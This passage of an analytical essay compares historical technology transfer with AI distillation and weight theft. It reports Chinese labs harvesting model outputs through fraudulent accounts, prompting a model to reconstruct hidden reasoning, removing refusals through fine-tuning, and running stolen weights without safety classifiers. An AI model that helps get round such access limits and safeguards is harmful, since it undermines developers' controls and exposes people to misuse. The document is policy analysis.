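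The Japanese result holds without textiles or exports to Asia, after accounting for each industry's use of steam power, and with later British or American patents. Other changes in Japan during the same years are harder to rule out as explanations. The Imperial College of Engineering produced its first graduates in 1879, and the Osaka Spinning Company opened with British machines in 1883. The industries that could gain most from British manuals could also gain most from trained engineers or imported machines, so the scores cannot separate the effect of books from the effect of people and equipment.

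Juhász and colleagues claim only that technical knowledge in the local language was necessary, not that it was sufficient. They give China as an example of a country where it was not enough. China had about 1,000 technical books in 1950 and more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, yet income per head in 1961 was barely above its 1950 level, and fast growth began only after 1976. They blame Mao's policies, especially the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution. They are probably right, but this kind of claim is hard to disprove, because if a country has the books and doesn't grow, it is always possible to attribute the failure to something else.

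### Furnaces built from books alone

Japan had already tried to learn from books with almost no other help. In the 1840s, after news arrived that Britain had defeated China in the First Opium War, Saga, one of the domains that lords governed under the shogun, set out to make Western weapons. Satsuma, another domain, soon followed. To cast iron cannon, they needed reverberatory furnaces, in which the flames pass over the metal while the fuel burns in a separate chamber. Work on such furnaces began at at least eleven sites between 1850 and 1868, according to Nakaoka in *The European Industrial Economy and the Endogenous Development in Asia*.

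The builders relied mainly on an 1826 Dutch book about the gun foundry at Liège, which circulated in three Japanese translations. They had hardly any direct guidance from foreign engineers until 1857. Many attempts failed, but the domains produced more than 200 iron cannon.

Satsuma also built a small steamboat from a Dutch textbook. A Dutch naval officer who saw it in 1858 estimated from the cylinder's size that the engine should have produced about twelve horsepower. It produced two or three, because steam leaked from many of its parts. The makers had no machine tools and had finished the brass with files and chisels. The officer still admired them, and doubted that any of his colleagues could have built an engine from a simple drawing without ever having seen one.

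The book had explained how a steam engine works but could not supply the lathes and boring machines that European engine builders took for granted. Men from Satsuma later visited the engine room of a Dutch warship and reported home that a workable engine seemed impossible without machine tools. Nakaoka considers this lesson the main benefit of the expensive effort. Satsuma had run out of money and abandoned a plan for fifteen warships by 1855, but its samurai now understood that Western weapons depended on industry and national wealth. At least 200 samurai went to Europe or the United States between 1862 and 1868, and several later led Japanese industry. By this account, even the failures added to Japan's absorptive capacity.

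### Soviet steelworks in China, with and without training

The best evidence on how useful machines are without training comes from China in the 1950s. The Soviet Union agreed to help build huge industrial complexes there, known as the 156 Projects, although the final number was 139. Each plant was to receive the latest Soviet equipment. Soviet experts would then spend about three years teaching its engineers, supervisors and skilled technicians. The engineers were to learn mathematics, physics and chemistry as well as how to run the machines.

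Deliveries ran late, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union abruptly withdrew its experts and stopped sending equipment. Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed the 304 steel plants in the programme up to 2000. When the experts left, 98 plants had received both equipment and training, 91 had received only equipment, and 115 had received neither and used old Chinese machinery.

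Three of these plants were meant to be copies of the same Soviet works in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. The instructors arrived late, partly because their interpreters were slow to learn Chinese. They trained the workers at Baotou but had to go home before reaching Tangshan. An American specialist named Clark, who toured the plants in the early 1960s, found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan he saw workers "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking" and an enormous amount of scrap.

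Across all 304 plants, equipment alone brought a temporary gain. At first, plants that received only machines produced no more than plants that received nothing. Their output was 12 per cent higher after seven years, but the advantage had disappeared after twenty. Plants with training produced 8 per cent more than those with equipment alone after two years, 19 per cent more after twenty and 49 per cent more after forty.

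The gap kept growing because the trained plants could replace their Soviet equipment. By the late 1960s that equipment was out of date, since steelmakers elsewhere had begun casting steel continuously instead of pouring it into separate moulds. China was then almost cut off from foreign technology. The trained plants, some of which had set up research laboratories on Soviet advice, were much more likely than plants that had received nothing to adopt continuous casting and another new process that blows oxygen through molten iron. Plants that had received only machines were no more likely to adopt them than plants that had received nothing.

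Training also improved everyday work. Soviet experts showed the plants how to check the composition of molten metal in two minutes instead of fifty, early enough to correct a bad batch. After China opened to trade in 1978, the trained plants exported about a third more steel to the West than plants that had received only equipment. They also bought fewer Western machines to replace their existing equipment and more to supplement it.

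These comparisons are fair only if chance decided which plants received what, and Giorcelli and Li make a good case that it did. The three groups had similar output, workforces and locations beforehand, and their output had followed the same trend. Officials could not easily redirect instructors and machines to a favoured plant, because each was so specific to the plant it was meant for. The figures come from state-owned plants' internal reports, which may contain errors but were not written for publicity. No plant received training without the equipment, so the study cannot show what instructors would have achieved on their own.

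The Soviet experts stayed for years and taught the existing staff, who remained after the experts left. Their example shows that outsiders can build absorptive capacity in a few years if the receiver lets them teach widely enough. This qualifies Cohen and Levinthal's doubts about buying such capacity from outside.

### How much of bomb-making is tacit

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, argues that the skill of designing nuclear weapons could die out if testing and design stopped and the designers retired without teaching successors. In their view, a country that later wanted a bomb would have to reinvent part of that skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who said they relied on judgement as well as physics. Computer programs only approximated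 an explosion, and designers learned from experience, including nuclear tests, when to trust them.

They also pointed to history. The founders of Los Alamos had expected designing the bomb to be a fairly small job and were badly wrong. Later programmes generally took longer than the American one, even though their leaders knew a bomb was possible. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, yet it took more than five years to build a bomb after deciding to do so in January 1947.

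However, slow programmes are weak evidence that bombs are hard to design, because producing the uranium or plutonium usually takes longest. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb within about three months of having the plutonium. The first tests by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all worked, which suggests that building a simple bomb does not require much inherited skill. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. In about three years they produced a design that experts thought would work. But they never had to build it, and laboratory staff calculated the results of any experiment they proposed, so they avoided most of the work in which tacit knowledge matters.

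Manufacturing gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument better support. In the 2000s the United States needed a secret material called Fogbank to refurbish its W76 warheads. A factory in Tennessee had made it until the late 1980s, but had kept few records, and most of the people who knew the process had left. The new batches had faults. Investigators eventually found that the old process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. The original makers had not known about it, so nobody could have written it down or stolen it.

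### Whether modern weapons are too complex to copy

Andrea and Mauro Gilli extended the argument to all advanced weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). They reasoned that copying saves time and money only if the copier can easily acquire the skills and factories it needs and the original maker's know-how spreads before the weapon is obsolete. Both conditions often held before the First World War. Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in December 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service less than three years later.

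Since then weapons have become far more complicated. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 used about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 uses 5.6 million. Every added part can interfere with others, and the margins for error are tiny. On one stealth aircraft, three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch too high made it visible to radar. Civilian factories have little use for such precision, so a strong car industry no longer helps a country much in making weapons. Even Japan, working with the United States on a fighter derived from the F-16, produced an aircraft that one scholar judged no better than the original and at least twice as expensive.

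Gilli and Gilli concluded that neither globalisation nor computer hacking would let China catch up easily. In one of their examples, an American spy ring told the Soviet navy how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The example also shows that a missing skill or tool is a barrier only until the receiver can get it elsewhere, because the Soviet Union then illegally bought suitable machines from companies in Japan and Norway.

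Their main case was China's J-20 stealth fighter, which they treated as an attempt to match the American F-22. The J-20 entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the F-22, and at first used Russian engines. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they said China was behind in stealth, jet engines and aerospace software.

The article soon drew responses in the journal that had published it, but later events count against it more than those responses did. Chinese engines now power the J-20, and outside estimates are that more than 300 have been built, compared with fewer than 200 F-22s. Two new Chinese stealth designs were seen flying in December 2024. In November 2025 China commissioned an aircraft carrier with electromagnetic catapults, which only the United States had previously put on a carrier. The Chinese carrier had already launched a new stealth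 fighter, the J-35, in trials. *The Emergence of an Air and Space Superpower* (McCabe 2026) describes several simultaneous revolutions in Chinese air and space power.

These successes show that complexity gave the United States less time than the article implied, although they do not settle whether the J-20 is as good as the F-22, because the relevant figures are secret. The article's account of why copying is hard may still be sound. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of China's current military capabilities to its absorption of foreign technology, but notes that advanced systems remain difficult to copy. Before the J-20 flew, China had spent decades assembling, modifying and redesigning Russian aircraft, which gave it the experience Gilli and Gilli thought a copier needed. China can also threaten American weapons without copying them, for example by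 using anti-ship missiles against carriers.

### A checklist for any channel

Three questions help in judging how much a channel will do for a follower.

1. What does it transfer? The answer may be a finished product, instructions, a skill, or just the news that something works. The Satsuma engine builders received instructions and lacked the skill. Tangshan received a product that its workers could run but not improve.

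2. What must the receiver supply? This includes materials, machines and electricity as well as people who understand the subject. It also matters whether the receiver can buy or learn whatever is missing, and how long that would take. Less than three years of teaching was enough at Baotou.

3. How fast does the acquired item lose value? A bomb design from 1945 would still destroy a city. The Tu-4 bomber was close to obsolete when it entered service, and the best Soviet steelmaking equipment of the 1950s lasted little more than ten years before something better replaced it.

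The second and third answers have to be read together. If a technology stays useful for ten years and a follower needs seven to obtain and master it, the follower can use it for three years before needing the next version. That short period of use hardly matters if the follower has learned enough in those seven years to make the next version itself, as the trained steel plants had.

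## Distillation: training a model on a rival's outputs

AI developers distil a model, called the teacher, by training a second model, the student, on its outputs. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Google makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner heads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

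The dispute is over companies distilling a competitor's model. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, restrict training competing models on their models' answers, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Distillation itself is legal, but breaking these terms is a breach of contract. In 2026 both companies and the US government accused Chinese developers of doing so on a very large scale.

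### From probabilities to answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. In the original method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The training software calculates a loss at each step:

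loss = −Σ p(i) × log q(i)

Here p(i) is the teacher's probability for token i, q(i) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The software adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the teacher gives three next words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.89. It would fall to 0.80 if the student matched the teacher exactly.

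The teacher's less likely choices are useful too. If a model that labels photographs gives a picture of a wolf a small probability of being a husky and almost none of being a teapot, the student can learn that wolves look more like huskies than teapots. Hinton and his colleagues gave these choices more influence by flattening the teacher's and student's probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T. They raised each probability to the power 1/T and rescaled the results to add up to 1. At T = 2, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07.

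A rival that buys access to a model through an API cannot use this method. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that an API does not give customers the necessary probabilities. They receive only the text. The rival therefore trains the student to reproduce the teacher's answers, and the loss for each answer becomes

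loss = −Σ log q(next token | question, answer so far)

where the sum covers the tokens in the answer. Developers use the same calculation in pretraining, but here a teacher model has written the text. If the teacher answered the same question a great many times, the average of this loss would equal the first loss added up over the answer. Both methods therefore push the student in the same direction. But a single answer shows only which token the software picked at each step, so the student needs many more examples.

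Distillation can be simple. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They trained Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on these examples. The paper is among more than 300 Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

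### Reasoning traces and grading

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and this trace can teach a student model more than the answer alone. A student trained on the answer "x = 7" learns little about algebra, but one trained on the working may learn a method that applies to other equations. Developers now tend to hide the traces or show customers only a summary. Lambert thinks Google stopped showing Gemini's traces because it feared distillation.

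Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports attempts by two Chinese companies to get around this. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and Moonshot AI tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Such a reconstruction may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but it could still be good training material if the steps are correct.

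A teacher model can also grade the student model's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training software makes the more successful attempts more likely in future. A computer can test whether a program runs, but an essay or a research plan is harder to score. Anthropic says DeepSeek gave Claude lists of criteria and had it grade answers against them. The teacher then supplies only the scores, and the student learns from its own attempts.

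The technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued that distillation is becoming more important because of its use during reinforcement learning. Lambert disagrees in *How distillation is used today*. He considers models unreliable as graders and the strongest models too expensive to query at the scale required, and he notes that the number of samples Anthropic reported was very small.

### What a student can and cannot learn from a teacher

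Distillation helps most when a developer moves into a field where it has little experience. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. A follower could collect a frontier model's answers to physics problems and use them for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. The follower's model would learn how to set out a solution and which steps to try first. Claude's skill at agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and works through many steps by itself, is another obvious target.

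The student must already be a capable model. Its knowledge of physics, programming and language comes mostly from its own pretraining. Toner told the Senate that distillation could let a developer shorten or skip some stages of training but not steal a whole model.

Reinforcement learning also has to be done on the student itself, because a model improves by having its own mistakes corrected, and another model's attempts contain different mistakes. Lambert says generating the student's attempts takes most of the computing in this stage. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that most of the large gains now come from reinforcement learning, and that the hard parts are engineering problems such as creating varied tasks and stopping a model from exploiting flaws in the scoring. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other companies' models, so he knows the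 method first-hand but has a reason to defend it.

DeepSeek provided some evidence for Beren's view when it published the details of its reasoning model R1. It had also trained a version with reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of reasoning. This version learned to reason, though it was less efficient to train and its output was somewhat odd. Examples from a teacher therefore save time but are not essential. The experiment does not rule out all outside help, because the pretraining text may have included other models' answers posted online.

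A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher. Anthropic's medium-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert attributes much of this to good distillation from unfinished versions of Opus. In April 2026 the White House stated that models made by unauthorised distillation do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. However, researchers have found that training on some teachers' answers makes a student worse, and that a smaller model may teach better than the most capable one.

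Safeguards are less likely to transfer than skills. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, but a rival that collects only Claude's answers to programming questions will not collect those refusals. The rival can choose whether to add safeguards of its own.

### What the companies and governments have reported

OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives in a memo on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models and obtain outputs for distillation" (quoted in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). It also accused them of finding ways round its access restrictions. Google reported similar attempts to extract Gemini's capabilities the same month.

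On 23 February, Anthropic accused three companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it wrote to two senators about Alibaba, whose accounts numbered almost 25,000, according to The Standard. In September, Anthropic reported a much larger total for Alibaba, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

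| Anthropic's disclosure (2026) | Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| June (for 22 April to 5 June) | Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| September (for May to July) | Alibaba | More than 151 million |

The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added. Anthropic says the Alibaba campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) gives a total of nearly 200 million exchanges for the five campaigns in the September disclosure.

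Anthropic attributed the February campaigns partly by matching network addresses and details of the requests to the companies' staff and systems. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

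These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and campaigns for tighter export controls, and no one else can see the traffic on its servers. They could also be too low, since they leave out whatever Anthropic failed to detect and any use of other American models.

Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, the phone maker Xiaomi and others of misusing their own users' data, some of which had allegedly gone to Claude for distillation. User data can supply the realistic questions a distiller needs, and Lambert says that finding good questions is now often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning set.

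The American government made the strongest claims. On 8 September 2026 its electronic intelligence agency (NSA), cyber defence agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They described distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' development, not a supplement to it.

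The Reuters review of November 2026 found that distillation was also common in ordinary Chinese research. In a paper published in April 2025, Alibaba researchers said they had used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material in languages other than Chinese. In another, published in February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, which helped them train a smaller model to organise such work. Much of this research aimed to make small models that were cheap to run, rather than to match the most advanced models.

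### What 28.8 million exchanges amount to

Anthropic's counts and the advisory's "billions of tokens" don't show how much training material the companies obtained, but a rough estimate is possible. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges reported in the June letter contained 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 English words, the total would be 57.6 billion tokens.

The 57.6 billion tokens in these exchanges would be a small amount for pretraining. DeepSeek reported pretraining V3, the model on which it built R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 57.6 billion is about 0.4 per cent of that. Training V3 on the exchanges would have taken a similar share of its pretraining computing, since the computing needed grows roughly in line with the amount of text. But 57.6 billion tokens would be a very large fine-tuning set. The one for Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, had about 20 billion.

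If the tokens cost $15 per million, which is within the range American companies have charged for output from their mid-priced models, the bill would be about $864,000. Lambert allowed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange when he estimated the size of the February campaigns, presumably because agentic coding involves long files and many steps. If the June exchanges were that long, they would total 288 to 720 billion tokens and cost $4.3 million to $10.8 million at the same price.

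Even the highest of these figures is small for a large AI company. The usual alternative is to pay experts in mathematics, medicine or law to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Beren notes that the companies that supply this work to American developers earn billions of dollars.

DeepSeek's claim to have trained V3 for $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek itself stated, and whatever American companies had spent to develop the teacher models. The three agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. By the same arithmetic, however, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would have cost about $4,500 at 2,000 tokens each, so adding their purchase price would hardly change the total.

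### Is distillation the core of Chinese AI development?

If distillation were the core of these companies' work, they would have achieved far less without it. The agencies' published evidence does not establish this, and there is a problem with the dates in their account of DeepSeek.

The agencies state that DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out after that, starting with Claude 3.7 in February 2025. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025, some of which could have learned from the later models. The January version of R1, which persuaded many people that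 China was catching up, could not have learned from them.

DeepSeek may still have trained on OpenAI's outputs. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are on the agencies' list for DeepSeek and were available early enough to be used. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of obtaining reasoning traces from its models. The obvious teacher for R1 would have been o1, the reasoning model it was competing with, but o1 is not on the agencies' list.

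They also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Restrictions on Fable 5 began on 12 June 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to affect Kimi K3. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) confirms that one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos models, so Moonshot may have collected such data without having time to make much use of it. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could use without OpenAI's API.

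The number of exchanges also matters, and it differs too much among the six accused companies for a single judgement to cover them all. DeepSeek, the best known, accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February. Lambert called this barely enough for a serious experiment and expected it to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He took the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns more seriously, because fine-tuning on that much data could noticeably improve a model. Alibaba's later campaign was many times larger again.

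The gap between the best American and Chinese models offers another test. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, estimates the gap using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, and then grew to about 9 by November 2025. A later comparison gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 163 and Kimi K3 a score of 158.

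The gap narrowed most before 2025, and most of that period came before late 2024, the date from which the agencies trace the campaigns. It widened during 2025, when by the agencies' account at least four of the six companies were distilling. If distillation were the main cause of the catch-up, the gap should have narrowed most while the companies were distilling most. The timing is only weak evidence against the agencies, because their phrase "at least late 2024" allows for an earlier start and because the gap jumps whenever either side releases a model. SCSP itself warns that the convergence does not show what caused it, and that benchmark scores cannot separate Chinese engineering from the effects of distillation.

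The scores may also overstate the Chinese models' abilities. Lambert believes that Chinese companies pay more attention to benchmarks than American ones do and look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish. Just Security reports that Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average since 2023.

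The catch-up has other good explanations. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion adjustable numbers, more than any previous open-weight model, and Moonshot had to pretrain all of them. Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology who testified to Congress in April 2026, described Chinese advances in quantisation, which stores those numbers less precisely so that a model needs less memory. Storing a number in 4 bits instead of 16 takes a quarter of the space. Moonshot built its Kimi K2 Thinking model to work at 4 bits from the start, which made it much cheaper to run. Such methods matter most to companies that are short of chips, and a company cannot learn them from Claude's answers to ordinary questions.

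Followers can also copy ideas without distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that organisations with abundant computing power, such as OpenAI and Google, produced many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models. Once o1 showed that a model could be trained to reason, other companies knew what to aim for, much as Soviet physicists did after Hiroshima.

Beren expects that ending distillation would do Chinese AI companies little lasting harm, because China has plenty of experts who could write training examples, and the companies use American models mainly because they are cheaper and more convenient. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt small independent companies more than large ones with data from their own products. Nobody has tested these predictions. Alibaba's traffic grew quickly,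 which suggests that the company, at least, considered the answers valuable.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner similarly told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be even the primary factor. The public evidence supports this view better than Washington's. The agencies presumably also have secret evidence, which may be stronger than the list of models they published.

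### China's replies and the role of the state

China flatly denied the allegations in public. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and said Chinese AI was the product of technological self-reliance. China's commerce ministry said the charge had no basis in fact or law. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, observed that Mao did not address any of the allegations about particular companies, nor had the companies publicly done so.

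Chinese officials had been more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were willing to act where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no specific commitment, according to the American official who described the meeting to Reuters.

Some Chinese commentators question the motives behind the accusations. A Fudan University commentary (2026) described the White House's April memo on distillation as an effort to keep access to frontier AI, and competition over it, in line with American interests. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers have also built products on Chinese open-weight models. But Chinese developers had published those models for others to use, whereas Anthropic had tried to prevent Chinese companies from using its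 models.

In January 2026 eight Chinese government agencies issued a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation, along with other kinds of training, but Reuters found no instruction in government documents to distil American models. The package's stated aim is to put cheap AI into factories, and a small model distilled from a Chinese teacher model would also serve that aim.

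The three American agencies claim only that the Chinese government "likely" knows about the campaigns. It would be surprising if it did not know, since American companies accused Chinese ones by name in February and American officials raised the matter in Chengdu. Knowing about a practice and allowing it involves much less state direction than the Soviet system, in which the government ordered particular technologies from spies. Chinese AI companies have commercial reasons to distil without orders, because they compete with one another as well as with American firms.

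Some state bodies appear to do their own distillation. In August 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patent applications and found that several institutions linked to the Chinese military had trained systems on American models' outputs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026). The state also uses the companies' models. SCSP found documented government use of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but only indirect links for MiniMax and Moonshot. So the Chinese state can benefit from distillation even when it doesn't organise the work.

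### How distillation compares with reverse engineering

Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, compare a distiller to a restaurant owner who orders a rival's best dish hundreds of times to work out the recipe. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but a distiller doesn't have to understand how the teacher model works, because the training software adjusts the student model until its answers resemble the teacher's.

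A distiller can also question the product, which Tupolev's engineers could not do with a B-29, though they could measure every part of it. Someone with access to Claude can request solutions to a thousand new problems, concentrating on whatever the student model does badly. The campaigns Anthropic described concentrated on a few skills, mostly programming and tool use.

A model's answers do not show how its developers cleaned the pretraining data or kept thousands of chips working together for months, just as a turbine blade does not show the furnace settings used to make it. A follower that has already pretrained a large model can add a rival's good answers to its own training process. A follower that has never pretrained one could fine-tune an existing open-weight model, as the Shanghai researchers did with Qwen, but would learn little about building a frontier model.

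Copies sometimes carry marks of their origin. Soviet copies of American chips reproduced the samples' flaws, and some Chinese models have generated replies identifying themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's text. Heavy copying may also crowd out original work, as spying seems to have done in East Germany. The Shanghai researchers, who used distillation themselves, warned in 2024 that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for others to make breakthroughs.

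Distillation is much faster than copying hardware. The Soviet Union took about seven years to produce its first copies of IBM's System/360, whereas MiniMax was collecting answers from a new Claude model within a day of its release. The original model's lead may also be short-lived. Lambert expected Claude to become less distinctive in agentic work within months, as other models caught up and gave distillers more teacher models to choose from.

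A distiller still has to wait until it can query the model. If a developer restricts a new model to its own staff, rivals cannot collect its outputs through an API, and the most direct way to obtain its capabilities is to steal the weights.

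## Theft of model weights and training secrets

A state stealing from an AI company can target model weights or training secrets. The weights are a complete model, which the thief can use once it has copied them onto suitable chips. Training secrets are the knowledge of how to build models, including algorithms, recipes for choosing and mixing training data, and chip and data centre designs. They help the thief build its next model, much as Klaus Fuchs's reports helped Soviet physicists build a bomb.

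### What each kind of theft gives a follower

To use stolen weights, a thief needs chips with enough memory, and software that performs the model's calculations in the right order. The weights come as tables of numbers, whose sizes and labels reveal much of the model's structure, so engineers who have built similar models could probably write this software. Even if they stole the original software too, they might have to rewrite some of it, because American companies tune their code for chips that the thief may not have.

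Someone who has a model's weights can do more than someone who distills the model through its API. They can ask as many questions as their chips allow, without paying for access or risking an account ban, and can read the chain of reasoning that developers now hide from customers. They can also see the probability of every token, which makes Hinton's original method of distillation possible. Instead of distilling the stolen model, they can also continue training it on their own data.

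The thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offers only by invitation, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis of the company's own report. Fable 5 has broader classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. A thief who copied the weights would run them without the classifiers. The model would still refuse some requests because it was trained to, but researchers have repeatedly removed this behavior from open-weight models with a little fine-tuning.

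Stolen weights lose most of their commercial value once the follower has an equally good model of its own. If Chinese models are about seven months behind, a model stolen on the day of its release would stay ahead of them for about seven months, and one stolen before its release would stay ahead for longer. Stolen weights may remain useful for dangerous purposes for longer still, because a model able to help someone make a biological weapon could still do so after better models had appeared.

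Training secrets are of little use without chips, data and engineers able to apply them, but they can be very valuable because better methods reduce the computing that training requires. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a company using methods two years out of date would need eight times as much computing as the leader for the same result. Stolen methods are therefore most useful to a company that is short of chips. But eight months after the theft, the thief would need twice as much computing as the leader unless its own researchers had made progress.

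The secrets are also harder to guard. A company can keep its weights on a few closely watched machines, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from the American research institute RAND, points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these methods. RAND lists 44 ways of stealing such knowledge.

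### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, describes five levels of security, which are the usual scale for judging how well a company protects its weights. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, defined by the people, time and money the attacker can devote to a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Assumed resources |
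|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' cyber agencies in their routine operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

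The report covers 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive helped write the report. Some require no hacking, such as bribing an employee or planting one. A company can defend well against most of them and still lose its weights through one it has neglected.

Level 5 is more an aim than a guarantee. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn it into detailed requirements, describes security that "could plausibly thwart" attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it. Sceptics doubt that a company could confine its weights to servers this secure without halting frontier training for months or years. If they are right, strong security would require some restraint in development.

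### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

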